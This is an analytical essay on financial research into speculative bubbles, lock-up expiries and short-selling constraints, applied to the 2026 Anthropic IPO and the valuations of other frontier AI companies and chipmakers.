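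Ofek and Richardson also link the end of lock-ups to the crash of the whole sector. By the summer of 2000, lock-ups had ended on shares worth almost $300 billion, and that total rose fastest around when prices peaked. In their account, insiders and venture capitalists who didn't share the public's optimism could finally sell. Once prices stopped rising, people who had bought only because prices were rising sold too.

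The timing of the collapse in internet shares fits the idea that newly released shares caused it, but the evidence from individual companies does not. Schultz (2008), in *Downward-Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares*, examined the weeks in March and April 2000 when internet shares lost more than half their value. If newly released shares were the cause, the shares of companies whose lock-ups had ended should have fallen the most. In a sample of 456 companies, those with lock-ups still in force did worse. The sector's daily returns were also almost unrelated to the number of lock-ups ending that day or the amount of new stock companies sold. Most of the decline matched a fall in the wider market, particularly among companies that investors had expected to grow fast.

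Defenders of the lock-up explanation could reply that investors may treat internet shares as substitutes for one another, so heavy selling of some companies' shares lowers the prices of the rest. Insiders also sold over many months, so a test based on the exact day a lock-up ended could miss the effect. But a theory in which the extra supply can lower any company's share price at any time is hard to test, and nobody has shown directly that the extra supply caused the crash.

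The effect of lock-up expiries on individual companies is much better established. Schultz found that internet companies' shares lost about 6% relative to other internet shares in the six days up to the end of their own lock-ups. That supports the prediction that a larger float lowers a company's share price, though the drop is far smaller than the collapse of 2000.

### Who was buying?

If Miller is right, doubters stayed out while enthusiasts bought. Some of the evidence fits. In March 2000, institutions such as pension and mutual funds held 26% of the typical internet company's shares, compared with 40% for other companies. Ofek and Richardson found that ten of the largest pension funds had 2.3% of their stock holdings in the internet sector, about half the sector's weight in the market.

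They also looked at the first day of trading in newly listed internet companies. The typical share rose 125% where large trades, which usually come from institutions, made up a small part of the total, and 27% where they were more common. This may mean that small investors drove prices up. But an exciting company would attract both small investors and a high price, so the comparison doesn't establish that one caused the other.

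*Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (Griffin, Harris and colleagues, 2011), however, found that institutions bought more of the new supply of technology shares than individuals did between 1997 and March 2000, and that hedge funds were the most aggressive. Institutions were net buyers even of shares in the six subsidiaries that Lamont and Thaler had identified as overpriced. In March 2000, institutions sold heavily while individuals bought faster than before. Griffin and colleagues agree with Schultz that the end of lock-ups did little to cause the reversal.

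Hedge funds are especially informative because, unlike most mutual funds, they can usually sell short. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) found that these funds invested heavily in technology shares, then reduced their holdings of particular companies before those companies' prices fell. Brunnermeier and Nagel infer that the managers knew about the bubble and chose to ride it. This timing is hard to reconcile with the idea that hedge funds were simply the most enthusiastic investors in the market, though it doesn't prove what the managers believed.

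Managers also risked losing clients if they stayed out of technology shares. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management, one of the best-known hedge funds of the 1990s, avoided them and fell behind its rivals. Its clients withdrew their money, and in March 2000, the month that prices peaked, it announced that it was closing.

The hedge funds' behaviour resembles the trading for resale that Harrison and Kreps describe, and internet shares changed hands quickly enough to fit that description. During the boom, about 15% of the typical internet company's float was traded every day, which Schultz calculates is equivalent to an average holding period of seven trading days. But the investors in Harrison and Kreps's model all believe their own forecasts, whereas the hedge funds seem to have been profiting from mistakes they expected others to make. In either case, the fact that expert investors own a company's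 shares is poor evidence that its price is reasonable.

### Evidence from other shares and from Chinese warrants

Finding out whether disagreement affects prices in ordinary times requires evidence from more than a few years of internet shares. Karl Diether, Christopher Malloy and Anna Scherbina tested this on American shares from 1983 to 2000 in "Differences of Opinion and the Cross Section of Stock Returns" (2002). They measured disagreement by how widely professional analysts' forecasts of a company's earnings differed. The fifth of companies with the most disagreement later returned about 9.5 percentage points a year less than the fifth with the least. The gap was widest among small companies.

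This result fits Miller's theory but not Diamond and Verrecchia's. If disagreement were simply a sign of risk, the disputed shares should have earned more, to compensate their owners. Another possible explanation is that uncertainty about a company with debts can lower the expected return on its shares even if nobody has overpaid, as Timothy Johnson showed in 2004.

Evidence on the cost of borrowing shares makes Miller's explanation more plausible. Lamont and Thaler cite Charles Jones and Lamont's finding that shares that were expensive to short had high prices and low later returns. This finding links low returns to short-sale constraints as well as to disagreement.

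The clearest example of people paying for the chance to resell comes from the Chinese put warrants mentioned earlier, which Wei Xiong and Jialin Yu studied in "The Chinese Warrants Bubble" (2011). Suppose a warrant lets its owner sell a share for 5 yuan, and the share trades at 20 yuan a few weeks before the warrant expires. The warrant will pay nothing unless the share loses more than three quarters of its value by then. Anyone who looks up the share price can see that the warrant is almost worthless.

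More than a dozen warrants reached this state between 2005 and 2008, yet each changed hands more than three times a day on average. Almost the only way to make money from one was to sell it before it expired.

Xiong and Yu attribute the bubble to short-sale constraints combined with differences in belief. The prices show that trading for resale can support a price far above any payoff a buyer could reasonably expect, but they are weaker evidence of what the buyers were thinking. Some may have disagreed about where the price would go next, while others may not have understood what they owned or may have enjoyed the gamble.

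### Where the theory holds

The evidence for the theory is strongest for companies with a small float, few shares to borrow and many short-term traders. In such companies, short-sale constraints can keep a price too high for months, and releasing more shares tends to lower it. But investors could borrow most shares for less than 0.2% a year, according to data Gene D'Avolio collected from April 2000 to September 2001, which Battalio and Schultz cite. Only about 9% of shares cost more than 1% a year to borrow, and large companies' shares were among the easiest to borrow, so the cost of borrowing can't have done much to hold up the prices of the largest technology companies.

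If doubters affected those prices by staying away, they stayed away because they were unwilling to bet against the stocks or because their rules prevented it. About 30% of mutual funds were allowed to sell short, and Lamont and Thaler report that only 2% did. Owen Lamont and Jeremy Stein found that short selling tended to decline as the market neared its peak, and that investors didn't make up for it by buying more put options.

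Economists still disagree about why investors did so little short selling. Doubters may have been sure that prices were too high but afraid of losing money before prices fell. If so, short-sale constraints, defined broadly to include that risk, did raise the whole market. Or, as Battalio and Schultz suggest, few investors may have been confident enough that prices were wrong. Both explanations predict little short selling and high prices, so trading records can't settle the question without evidence of what investors believed at the time.

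## Do shares in frontier AI companies meet the conditions?

Frontier AI companies differ widely in the size of their float, how easy their shares are to sell short and how often the shares trade, which were the conditions that mattered in the dot-com bubble. Nobody can short a privately held lab's shares, but those shares seldom change hands. Anthropic listed only a small portion of its shares and they trade heavily, but doubters had several ways to bet against the company within days of listing. Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia have enormous floats, and their shares are easy to borrow for short selling.

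Investors disagree about AI companies. The Economist's *AI bubble fears in focus* reported interviews with three of America's best-known short sellers. Jim Chanos saw exuberance like that of 25 years earlier, Carson Block didn't think there was a big bubble, and Andrew Left expected prices to deflate at some point without a crash. Ordinary investors probably disagree too, since even people who make a living by betting against overpriced shares do.

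### Privately held labs

Someone who thinks a private lab is overvalued can only stay out of its funding rounds. Even a shareholder who turns pessimistic may be unable to sell. Before the listing, Forge, a marketplace for private shares, would not arrange trades in Anthropic's shares without the company's explicit approval. Staff usually have to wait for a sale that the company organises. In October 2025, for example, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares to a group of investors at a $500 billion valuation.

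These conditions are close to Miller's assumption that short selling is impossible. The resale option should add less to the price, because an owner can't sell whenever a more optimistic buyer appears. However, investors in a late funding round may be counting on one large resale to the public after the company lists. They also see confidential accounts and can consider why other investors declined, so they may correct for the winner's curse better than most investors.

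Reported valuations of private companies can be too high even if nobody is too optimistic. Investors in a funding round usually receive preferred shares, which often entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. The reported valuation is the price of the newest preferred shares multiplied by the total number of shares, as if every share were worth the same.

Suppose a company is equally likely to be sold for $1 billion or for $200 million. An investor pays $100 million for preferred shares that make up a tenth of the company. If the company sells for $1 billion, the investor's tenth is worth $100 million. If it sells for $200 million, the investor gets the $100 million back before other shareholders are paid. The investor receives $100 million either way, so the price is fair. Newspapers report a valuation of $1 billion, but the company is worth only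 $600 million on average.

William Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured this effect in "Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality" (2020). They used legal filings to value each class of share in 135 American companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They estimated that the reported valuations were on average 48% higher than the companies' actual value, and that ordinary shares were worth much less than the price of the newest preferred shares.

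Anthropic also issued several classes of preferred shares, at prices from $2.57 to $30 by 2024, according to Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that its last private round raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. When Anthropic listed six months later, the price the public paid for ordinary shares valued it at about $1.1 trillion, or roughly $1 trillion without the money it had just raised. So the special rights of preferred shares probably didn't inflate the $965 billion by much, unless Anthropic's prospects improved a lot in those six months. Such rights matter most when a company might sell for less than its investors paid.

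Small investors had to find other ways to invest in the labs. Some bought funds that held private Anthropic shares (Malik, 2026, *Anthropic's Paid Users Reportedly Doubled Ahead Of IPO*). If a fund creates new shares whenever people want to buy, its price stays close to the value of its holdings, but a fund with a fixed number of shares can become much more expensive than what it owns.

Destiny Tech100, a fund whose largest holding was SpaceX, is the best-known example. It listed in New York in March 2024. Its managers had valued its holdings at about $5 per share at the end of 2023, but two weeks after the listing, its shares traded at around $100. As with 3Com and Palm, people were paying far more for an asset in one form than it cost in another. But most of them couldn't buy SpaceX shares directly, so the premium partly reflected a lack of access.

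Others bet on Anthropic's valuation through perpetual futures, contracts that track a price and never expire. When more people want to bet on a rise than on a fall, they pay the people betting on a fall. Protos' *Crypto traders paid 8,700% annualized fees to bet on Anthropic* reported that some buyers paid 1% an hour while Anthropic was still private. In principle, a doubter could have collected that fee. But the market capped the total size of the bets, so the fee is better evidence of how eager a few traders were than of the price of Anthropic's real shares.

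### Anthropic's listing

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Stronger demand let it sell 980 million at $83. The banks running the sale then used an option to sell 147 million more, which raised the IPO's proceeds from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion. A private share sale at the same time brought in another $26 billion, according to Dina's *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (2026). Part of the total went to co-founders who sold some of their own shares.

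Trading began on 19 November. The valuations below multiply each price by all 13.4 billion shares.

| | Share price | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $1.11 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $1.49 trillion |
| Close, 20 November | $88.30 | $1.18 trillion |
| Morning of 24 November | $77.80 | $1.04 trillion |
| Lowest price, late November | $73.85 | $0.99 trillion |
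| Afternoon of 2 December | $109.92 | $1.47 trillion |

Some reports gave much lower valuations. *The "Jensen Effect"* (FitzGerald, 2026) put the figure at about $601 billion on 24 November, which matches the value of the Class A shares alone. Anthropic also has 5.64 billion Class N shares, held mainly by its business partners. A valuation of the whole company should include these, because they have the same rights as Class A shares except for voting and conversion (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

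The 1.127 billion shares in the offering were about 8.4% of the company, as Michael Kramer calculated in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Trading in these shares, plus any that staff sold, moved the whole company's valuation by almost $500 billion between the late November low and 2 December.

Palm's float was also small, at about 5% of the company. But Miller's argument depends on the float's size relative to the money optimists have. A few enthusiasts could have owned all of Palm's float, whereas the buyers of Anthropic's needed over $90 billion. The least optimistic investor needed to buy the last of Anthropic's float was therefore probably much closer to average opinion than the one needed for Palm's.

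On the first day, 857 million shares changed hands, or three quarters of the offering. At a typical internet company in the dot-com boom, 15% of the float traded each day. But this comparison overstates the evidence for the theory, because opening days are unusually busy: investors who received shares at the offer price often sell at once. If buyers are mainly paying for the chance to resell, turnover should stay high for months.

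The float will grow quickly. Staff could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, and Anthropic's prospectus sets out when other holders may sell.

| Date | Shares that become free to sell | Total that holders could trade | Proportion of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 1,127 million sold in the IPO and up to 315 million held by staff | 1.44 billion | 11% |
| 15 December | up to 303 million | 1.75 billion | 13% |
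| 5 January 2027 | up to 303 million | 2.05 billion | 15% |
| 19 January | up to 353 million | 2.40 billion | 18% |
| 2 February | up to 353 million | 2.75 billion | 21% |
| Two trading days after the 2026 results | about 1.7 billion | 4.5 billion | 33% |

At $110 a share, the four lock-up releases from 15 December to 2 February are worth about $144 billion, and more follow later in 2027. For comparison, lock-ups had ended on almost $300 billion of shares across the whole internet sector by the summer of 2000.

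### How easily can doubters bet against Anthropic?

Investors who doubted Anthropic's valuation soon had ways to bet against its shares. By 22 November, the fund company Leverage Shares by Themes was promoting two funds that gain when the shares fall, in *How to Short Anthropic (ANT)* (2026). *US venues to roll out Anthropic options* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that American exchanges began trading options on the shares on 23 November. By the same day, the prediction market Kalshi had launched perpetual futures on Anthropic, according to *Kalshi launches Anthropic perps, adds eight more major corporate contracts* (Bulusu, 2026). CME Group, which runs the largest derivatives exchange, plans to start trading futures on the shares on 21 December, according to *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026).

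Many people used these products to bet that the share price would fall. FitzGerald quotes the Bloomberg analyst Eric Balchunas as saying he had never before seen funds betting against a single company attract more interest than those betting on it. Funds that bet against a share work better for short-term bets than for long-term ones. A fund that delivers twice the opposite of each day's move loses 4% if the share rises 10% one day and falls 10% the next, while the share loses only 1%. Someone who expects the price to fall eventually could lose much of their money to swings like these before it does.

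Options and futures do not remove the need to borrow shares either. A dealer who sells a put option will lose money if the share price falls, so the dealer usually sells the share short as protection. If borrowing the share is expensive, the dealer charges more for the put. High borrowing costs also push the futures price below the share price. If futures on Anthropic trade well below its shares after allowing for interest, researchers can infer that doubters still have to pay a lot to bet against the company.

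The cost of borrowing the shares is therefore the most important missing number. Another useful measure is *short interest*, the number of shares sold short, usually given as a percentage of the float. Official American figures come out twice a month, about eleven days after the date they describe, according to ORTEX's *Short Interest*. On that schedule, the first figures to cover Anthropic should arrive around 11 December. Investing.com's *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears* describes short selling as already rising before the first December release.

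CoreWeave, which rents compute to AI companies, shows how expensive borrowing shares can be after a listing. According to AllMind AI's *CoreWeave shares surge amid short sellers' pain*, an automated market summary, CoreWeave's shares rose 287% after its March 2025 IPO. Short sellers had sold 32% of the float, were paying more than 150% a year to borrow shares, and had unrealized losses of $1.6 billion. At that rate, a short seller who was right to doubt CoreWeave could still have lost money by being a few months early. Anthropic's float is worth many times more than CoreWeave's short positions were, so its shares should be easier to borrow.

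The first days of options trading seem to support Miller. Anthropic's shares fell on 23 November, the day it began, while other technology shares rose. The next day, Anthropic's shares dropped below the offer price. But Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported that traders bought options to bet on a rebound as well as on further losses. The shares then gained 34% in the week to 2 December, while the options and the funds were still available, so easier short selling can't be the whole explanation for the price changes.

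Some doubters may also be unwilling to bet against a share even when they can. Chanos closed his firm to outside investors in 2023 after clients withdrew money. The US Department of Justice's 2021 investigation of short sellers led Block to move partly into other kinds of investing and resulted in 17 counts of securities fraud against Left. Such experiences reduce the number of specialists willing to short an overpriced share, whatever the cost of borrowing it.

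Analysts' published opinions vary less than those of the short sellers. Moadel reports that 14 of the 17 analysts covering Anthropic recommend buying the shares, three recommend holding and none recommends selling. Their average target price is $131. But analysts' employers often want business from the companies the analysts cover, so a lack of "sell" ratings is weak evidence that doubters are rare.

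### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX acquired the AI developer xAI in February 2026 and listed a few months later. None of its existing shareholders sold shares in the IPO, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. The float therefore consisted only of newly issued shares at first, and lock-ups kept existing shareholders from selling. Anthropic's co-founders sold shares in its IPO and its staff could sell on the first day, so insiders' opinions could affect the price sooner.

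Doubters can bet against SpaceX in much the same ways. Futures on SpaceX and 54 other shares began trading on 27 July, according to The Standard's *CME launches single stock futures trading 55 US equities*. Investment Week's *IG unveils ‘world’s first’ daily Anthropic options* (2026) reported that the broker IG offered daily options on SpaceX before it offered them on Anthropic.

SpaceX's share price is a poor guide to opinion about frontier AI, however, because the company also launches rockets and sells satellite internet access. An investor might buy the shares for the rocket business and think little of xAI. In Scheinkman and Xiong's model, a company has a smaller speculative premium if its businesses offset each other. SpaceX's rocket and AI businesses don't obviously offset each other, and its plans for data centres in space make both depend on some of the same hopes.

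OpenAI had filed listing documents with the SEC by July 2026 and could list before the end of the year, according to Risk.net's *SpaceX gives CME's single-stock futures a much-needed boost*. As of early December, public reports gave no sign that its shares had started trading. Until they do, doubters can decline to buy OpenAI's shares but can't sell them short, as was the case with Anthropic before November.

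### Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, and Nvidia makes most of the chips that the labs use. All three have been listed for decades, and most of their shares can be freely traded. Their owners include pension funds and index funds, which buy shares in every large company regardless of opinions about its prospects. A small group of enthusiasts could not own all their shares, so the least optimistic owner is unlikely to be much more optimistic than the average investor.

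Shorting shares in these companies is also cheap and simple. Dealers have traded options on them for many years, and CME Group (2026) included Alphabet and Nvidia in its new futures. The companies also have long records of profit, which leave less room for reasonable disagreement than there is about a lab that is a few years old. Because Alphabet and Microsoft earn most of their money from older businesses, disagreement about AI affects only part of their value.

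Doubters have been using these opportunities. Average short interest in North American information technology companies reached 6.44% of all shares at the end of January 2026, up from 4.99% a year earlier, according to S&P Global's *Short interest in IT stocks reaches 13-month high in January* (2026). In early November, short interest rose in most of the AI companies that one data provider tracks, according to Equibles' *Short Interest Rose in 14 of 16 AI Stocks in Early November*.

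High short interest is hard to interpret. It shows that many investors think a share is overpriced, which points to disagreement, but also that they have been able to bet against it, which should bring the price down. Only the cost of borrowing the share can show whether other doubters find it too expensive to short. For very large companies, that cost is usually close to zero.

Alphabet, Microsoft or Nvidia could still be overpriced, but a small float and scarce shares can't be the reason. Doubters may hold back from betting against them because they fear a long wait or a sharp rise in the price, as they did in 1999. Everyone may also be too optimistic at once.

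### Betting against suppliers and lenders

An investor who doubts OpenAI but can't short it can instead short a listed company that would suffer if OpenAI failed. CoreWeave is a common choice, and in early June it had one of the largest increases in short interest among the companies covered by Schwab's *Short Interest Monitor* (2026). Another such company is SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, which has put a large part of its money into OpenAI. Investors can also bet against a company's debt. In late 2025, some who doubted the AI boom bought insurance against a default by Oracle, which had borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI.

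Indirect bets can lose money even when the doubter is right about the lab. On 23 November, technology shares rallied because Jensen Huang had returned as Nvidia's chief executive, while Anthropic's shares fell. Anyone betting against Anthropic by shorting Nvidia would have lost money that day. *Anthropic's $83 IPO* (Singh, 2026) reports that on 20 November Nvidia fell about 14% and Anthropic less than 10%, so the same bet would have made money. But Nvidia was also facing reports of an accounting investigation, which were unrelated to investors' opinions of Anthropic.

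Such bets also do little to correct the lab's own share price, because selling CoreWeave short adds only to the supply of CoreWeave shares. Short selling could still affect the labs by making it harder for their suppliers to raise money, but this is slower and less certain. So a private lab can keep a valuation that only optimists accept, even while doubters drive down the shares of companies linked to it.

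### What the next lock-up dates can test

If the small float is holding up Anthropic's price, its shares should do worse than other AI companies' shares around the share releases on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. The effect should be larger when holders sell more. An employee who is free to sell but keeps the shares adds as much to demand as to supply, so a release followed by few sales should barely move the price.

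Turnover can help separate Miller's effect from the resale option, since in Hong and colleagues' model a larger float reduces turnover only if buyers are paying for the chance to resell. If it turns out that Anthropic's shares were already cheap to borrow in November, a shortage of shares to borrow can't have kept doubters from shorting them.

Releasing more shares doesn't always make them easier to borrow right away. In August 2025, J.P. Morgan released 11.5 million shares in Circle, a company that issues digital currency, from their lock-up early. Investors were still borrowing 83% of the shares available to lend afterwards, according to EquiLend, which attributes this to short sellers betting ahead of the main lock-up expiry. If short sellers do the same with Anthropic, some of the fall in its share price could come before each lock-up expiry, followed by a rebound as they buy shares back.

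Four releases are too few to detect an effect of the size seen in the dot-com bubble. Ofek and Richardson found an average fall of 5.3% over ten days across 305 companies. Suppose Anthropic's shares typically move by 5% a day, which is less than they moved on 20 or 24 November. They would then typically move by about 16% in either direction over ten trading days. Averaging over four releases would reduce this to about 8%, which is still larger than the 5.3% fall. Distinguishing a 5% fall from chance with reasonable confidence would take about forty releases, or fewer if Anthropic were compared with similar companies.

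Other news also falls around the same dates. On Anthropic's second day of trading, stock markets were falling around the world, and Singh notes that the sell-off had begun before the listing. CME's futures are due six days after the first December release, so either could cause a fall in late December. The largest release, of about 1.7 billion shares, comes two trading days after the annual results, so investors will also be reacting to Anthropic's profits or losses.

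A rising price wouldn't refute the theory either. Good news could raise every investor's valuation by more than the extra shares lower the price, so Anthropic's shares would still rise, but by less than they would have without the extra shares. A fairer test would combine Anthropic's lock-up dates with those of SpaceX, CoreWeave, the chipmaker Cerebras and other recent AI listings, and compare each company with its peers.

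## Is disagreement the best explanation of AI valuations?

AI companies could have high valuations even if every investor agreed about them. Their future profits may justify the prices. Uncertainty about growth may make the companies worth more than a typical forecast implies. High prices may also finance the investment that later makes the companies worth that much. Disagreement is needed to explain only the part of the valuations that these explanations don't account for.

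### How much would the labs have to earn?

Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, then reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). The labs also quote *annualized revenue*, roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*. Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, but the company has since made an operating profit.

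OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its adjusted operating loss was about $10.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026), so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from about $2.50 in the second quarter. Annualized revenue then stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, and the quarter was running nearly 20% below OpenAI's own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

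Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.1 trillion. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year, Anthropic pays no dividends and issues no new shares, and in ten years the company is worth 20 times its annual profit. Its value must then grow to $2.85 trillion, which requires an annual profit of $143 billion. The revenue needed to earn that profit depends on the company's profit margin.

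| Profit per dollar of revenue | Anthropic at $1.1 trillion | Anthropic at $1.5 trillion | OpenAI at $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $1,430 billion (36% growth a year) | $1,950 billion (40%) | $1,620 billion (42%) |
| 20 cents | $710 billion (27%) | $970 billion (31%) | $810 billion (32%) |
| 30 cents | $480 billion (22%) | $650 billion (26%) | $540 billion (27%) |

The growth rates start from annualized revenue of $65 billion for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation in November and has put off listing until 2027. The $1.5 trillion column uses Anthropic's *fully diluted* valuation, which includes shares the company may have to issue later, such as to staff with options. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.75 trillion when the shares closed at $97.17, which implies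 about 18 billion shares instead of 13.4 billion.

Revenue of $710 billion is about what Walmart takes in each year, and about half of what businesses outside China spend on enterprise software. Very few companies have grown by 27% a year for a decade, and most of those that did started small. But Anthropic's annualized revenue rose sevenfold in seven months. If it doubles in the coming year, growth of 21% a year over the following nine years would be enough to reach $710 billion.

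At least one careful outsider thinks the price is about right, and his valuation doesn't depend on a resale option or on pessimists being absent from the market. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, used the prospectus to value the company at $1.48 trillion, based on revenue of nearly $1 trillion in 2036 and an operating margin of about 27%, according to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a Chinese news summary. That comes to about $82 a share on the fully diluted count, almost exactly the offer price. *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) describes the result as the most likely path and invites readers to choose their own.

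The same exercise can support very different prices. Damodaran's estimates of Anthropic's revenue in 2036 range from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best. With a profit of 20 cents on each dollar of revenue and the other assumptions unchanged, the company would be worth about $310 billion in the worst case and $2.3 trillion in the best. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, objects that nobody can forecast the cash flows of a company whose main product barely existed a few years ago, so the inputs matter far more than the mathematics.

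Anthropic's costs make the range wider, because profits will fall much further than revenue if sales disappoint. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company has committed to $637 billion of computing costs, with minimum payments that it owes whether or not it uses the capacity, while many customers pay by usage and can leave. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

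Revenue also doesn't fully explain which lab investors value more. In spring 2026 Martin Peers, of The Information, pointed out that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in annualized revenue, by $30 billion to about $24 billion. Yet their latest funding rounds valued Anthropic at $380 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion. Timing explained part of this gap, because Anthropic's revenue had more than doubled since its round in February. By November the gap in valuation relative to revenue had mostly closed. OpenAI was asking for a valuation of 25 times its annualized revenue, and Anthropic's offer price valued it at 23 times its July annualized revenue, on a fully diluted share count. Private investors had evidently responded to revenue, even though nobody could sell either company short.

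It is much easier to argue that fundamentals explain Nvidia's valuation. The company had revenue of $81.6 billion in a single quarter early in 2026 and was valued at $3.6 trillion in November, about eleven times a year's revenue at that rate. If it continues to keep half of its revenue as profit, growth of 11% a year would justify the price on the same assumptions, though competition could cut that margin.

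### Why uncertainty can raise a price

Pastor and Veronesi's 2006 explanation of the dot-com boom relies on compounding growth. If a company grows faster than expected, it gains more value than it would lose if growth fell short by the same amount, so a wider range of possible growth rates raises its average value.

Suppose a company earns $1 a share, pays no dividends, and will sell for 20 times its profit in ten years. Investors want a 10% annual return and agree on how likely each rate of profit growth is.

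| Yearly growth for ten years | Average profit in year ten | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for certain | $6.19 | $48 |
| 10% or 30%, equally likely | $8.19 | $63 |
| 0% or 40%, equally likely | $14.96 | $115 |

Expected growth is 20% in every row, but the share is worth more than twice as much in the last row as in the first. Nobody is overconfident or plans to resell. Half the time, growth turns out to be zero and the share is worth only $8, so a crash would not prove that $115 was a mistake.

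The same two forecasts can produce an even higher price if different investors hold them. Suppose half of investors are sure of 0% growth and the other half are sure of 40%. The average valuation is still $115, but if nobody can sell short and the optimists have enough money to buy every share, the price is $223. In this example, uncertainty raises the price from $48 to $115, and disagreement raises it further to $223. The two are easy to confuse because people can reasonably disagree about a company whose future is uncertain.

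Uncertainty probably adds less to Anthropic's value than it does in the example, because Anthropic is already large. If its revenue grew 40% a year for ten years, it would reach almost $1.9 trillion, more than in Damodaran's best case. Suppose Damodaran's three cases were equally likely. They imply growth of about 12%, 31% and 37% a year, an average of 27%. If Anthropic were certain to grow 27% a year, its revenue would reach about $695 billion. The average revenue across the three cases is $900 billion, so uncertainty would raise expected revenue by about 30%.

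Pastor and Veronesi tested their explanation of Nasdaq prices against the index's volatility. Uncertainty large enough to justify the prices of March 2000 should also have made them very volatile, and they were. Anthropic's price has been volatile too. On the assumptions above, its rise from $0.99 trillion in late November to $1.47 trillion on 2 December implies that investors raised their forecast of annual growth over a decade from 26% to 31%. That is a big revision within days and without new financial accounts. A change in how much risk investors would accept, or in which investors were buying, might explain part of it.

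### Can high prices justify themselves?

In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) describes an economy in which high valuations bring about the growth that supports them. All investors in this model have the same beliefs, which are correct as long as everyone holds them.

Normally each extra machine earns less than the last, because there are only so many workers to use it. Caballero assumes that AI can do some of the workers' tasks. Companies can then add machines and AI labour together, and the return on new capital stays flat until data, compute or the way companies organise their work limits AI.

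AI also moves income from wages to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income as they get richer. When people save more, investors accept a lower return, which makes assets more valuable. An asset that earns $6 a year forever is worth $100 to investors who require a 6% return and $150 to investors who require 4%.

Together, these effects can give the economy two stable states, one with little capital, no AI and a high required return, and another with a lot of capital, AI in full use and a low required return. Moving from the first to the second takes a long period of heavy investment, which companies in the model make only when share prices are high.

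Economists measure this with Tobin's *q*, the market value of capital divided by its replacement cost. In Caballero's model, the capital stock grows at a yearly rate of *ψ* ln *q* − *δ*, where *δ* is the rate at which equipment wears out and *ψ* is how strongly investment responds to prices. With a *δ* of 5% and a *ψ* of 0.5, for example, the capital stock stays constant when *q* is about 1.11. If optimism pushes *q* to 1.25, it grows by about 6% a year.

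The boom starts when investors become optimistic together. Share prices jump, companies invest, AI spreads, owners grow richer and save more, and the required return falls. Eventually *q* returns to its starting level, but the economy has far more capital. If investors lose confidence halfway, *q* drops, companies stop replacing worn-out equipment, and the economy slides back to where it began. Their pessimism is self-fulfilling, as the optimism was, because it stops the investment.

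Short-sale constraints play no part in Caballero's model, where someone who sells short while everyone else stays confident loses money. Caballero calls the paper a "possibility argument" and offers no evidence that the economy is on a path to the high-capital state. The transition also requires that new capital be neither too cheap nor too expensive to install quickly. Since the model has only one kind of capital, it can explain high prices across the AI industry but not why one lab should be worth more than another. OpenAI's investors could lose everything even if the economy reaches the high-capital state, because the profits could go to someone else.

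### What interest rates suggest

Investors of every opinion own government bonds, which are also easy to bet against. Bond prices should therefore reflect average opinion more closely than the share price of a newly listed lab does.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish use this idea in "Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates". People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer, and none if they expect it to kill them, so either belief should raise interest rates. In a simple version of the standard formula, the interest rate after inflation equals people's impatience plus the growth they expect in their spending. With impatience of 1% and expected growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If expected growth rose to 10%, the rate would be 11%. Long-term rates were far below that, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not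 expect transformative AI soon.

In "Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?" (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US bond yields typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. They interpret this as a drop in expected growth, or in the perceived chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or the end of scarcity. But there were only a few releases, other news moved bonds in the same weeks, and a long-awaited model could have disappointed investors.

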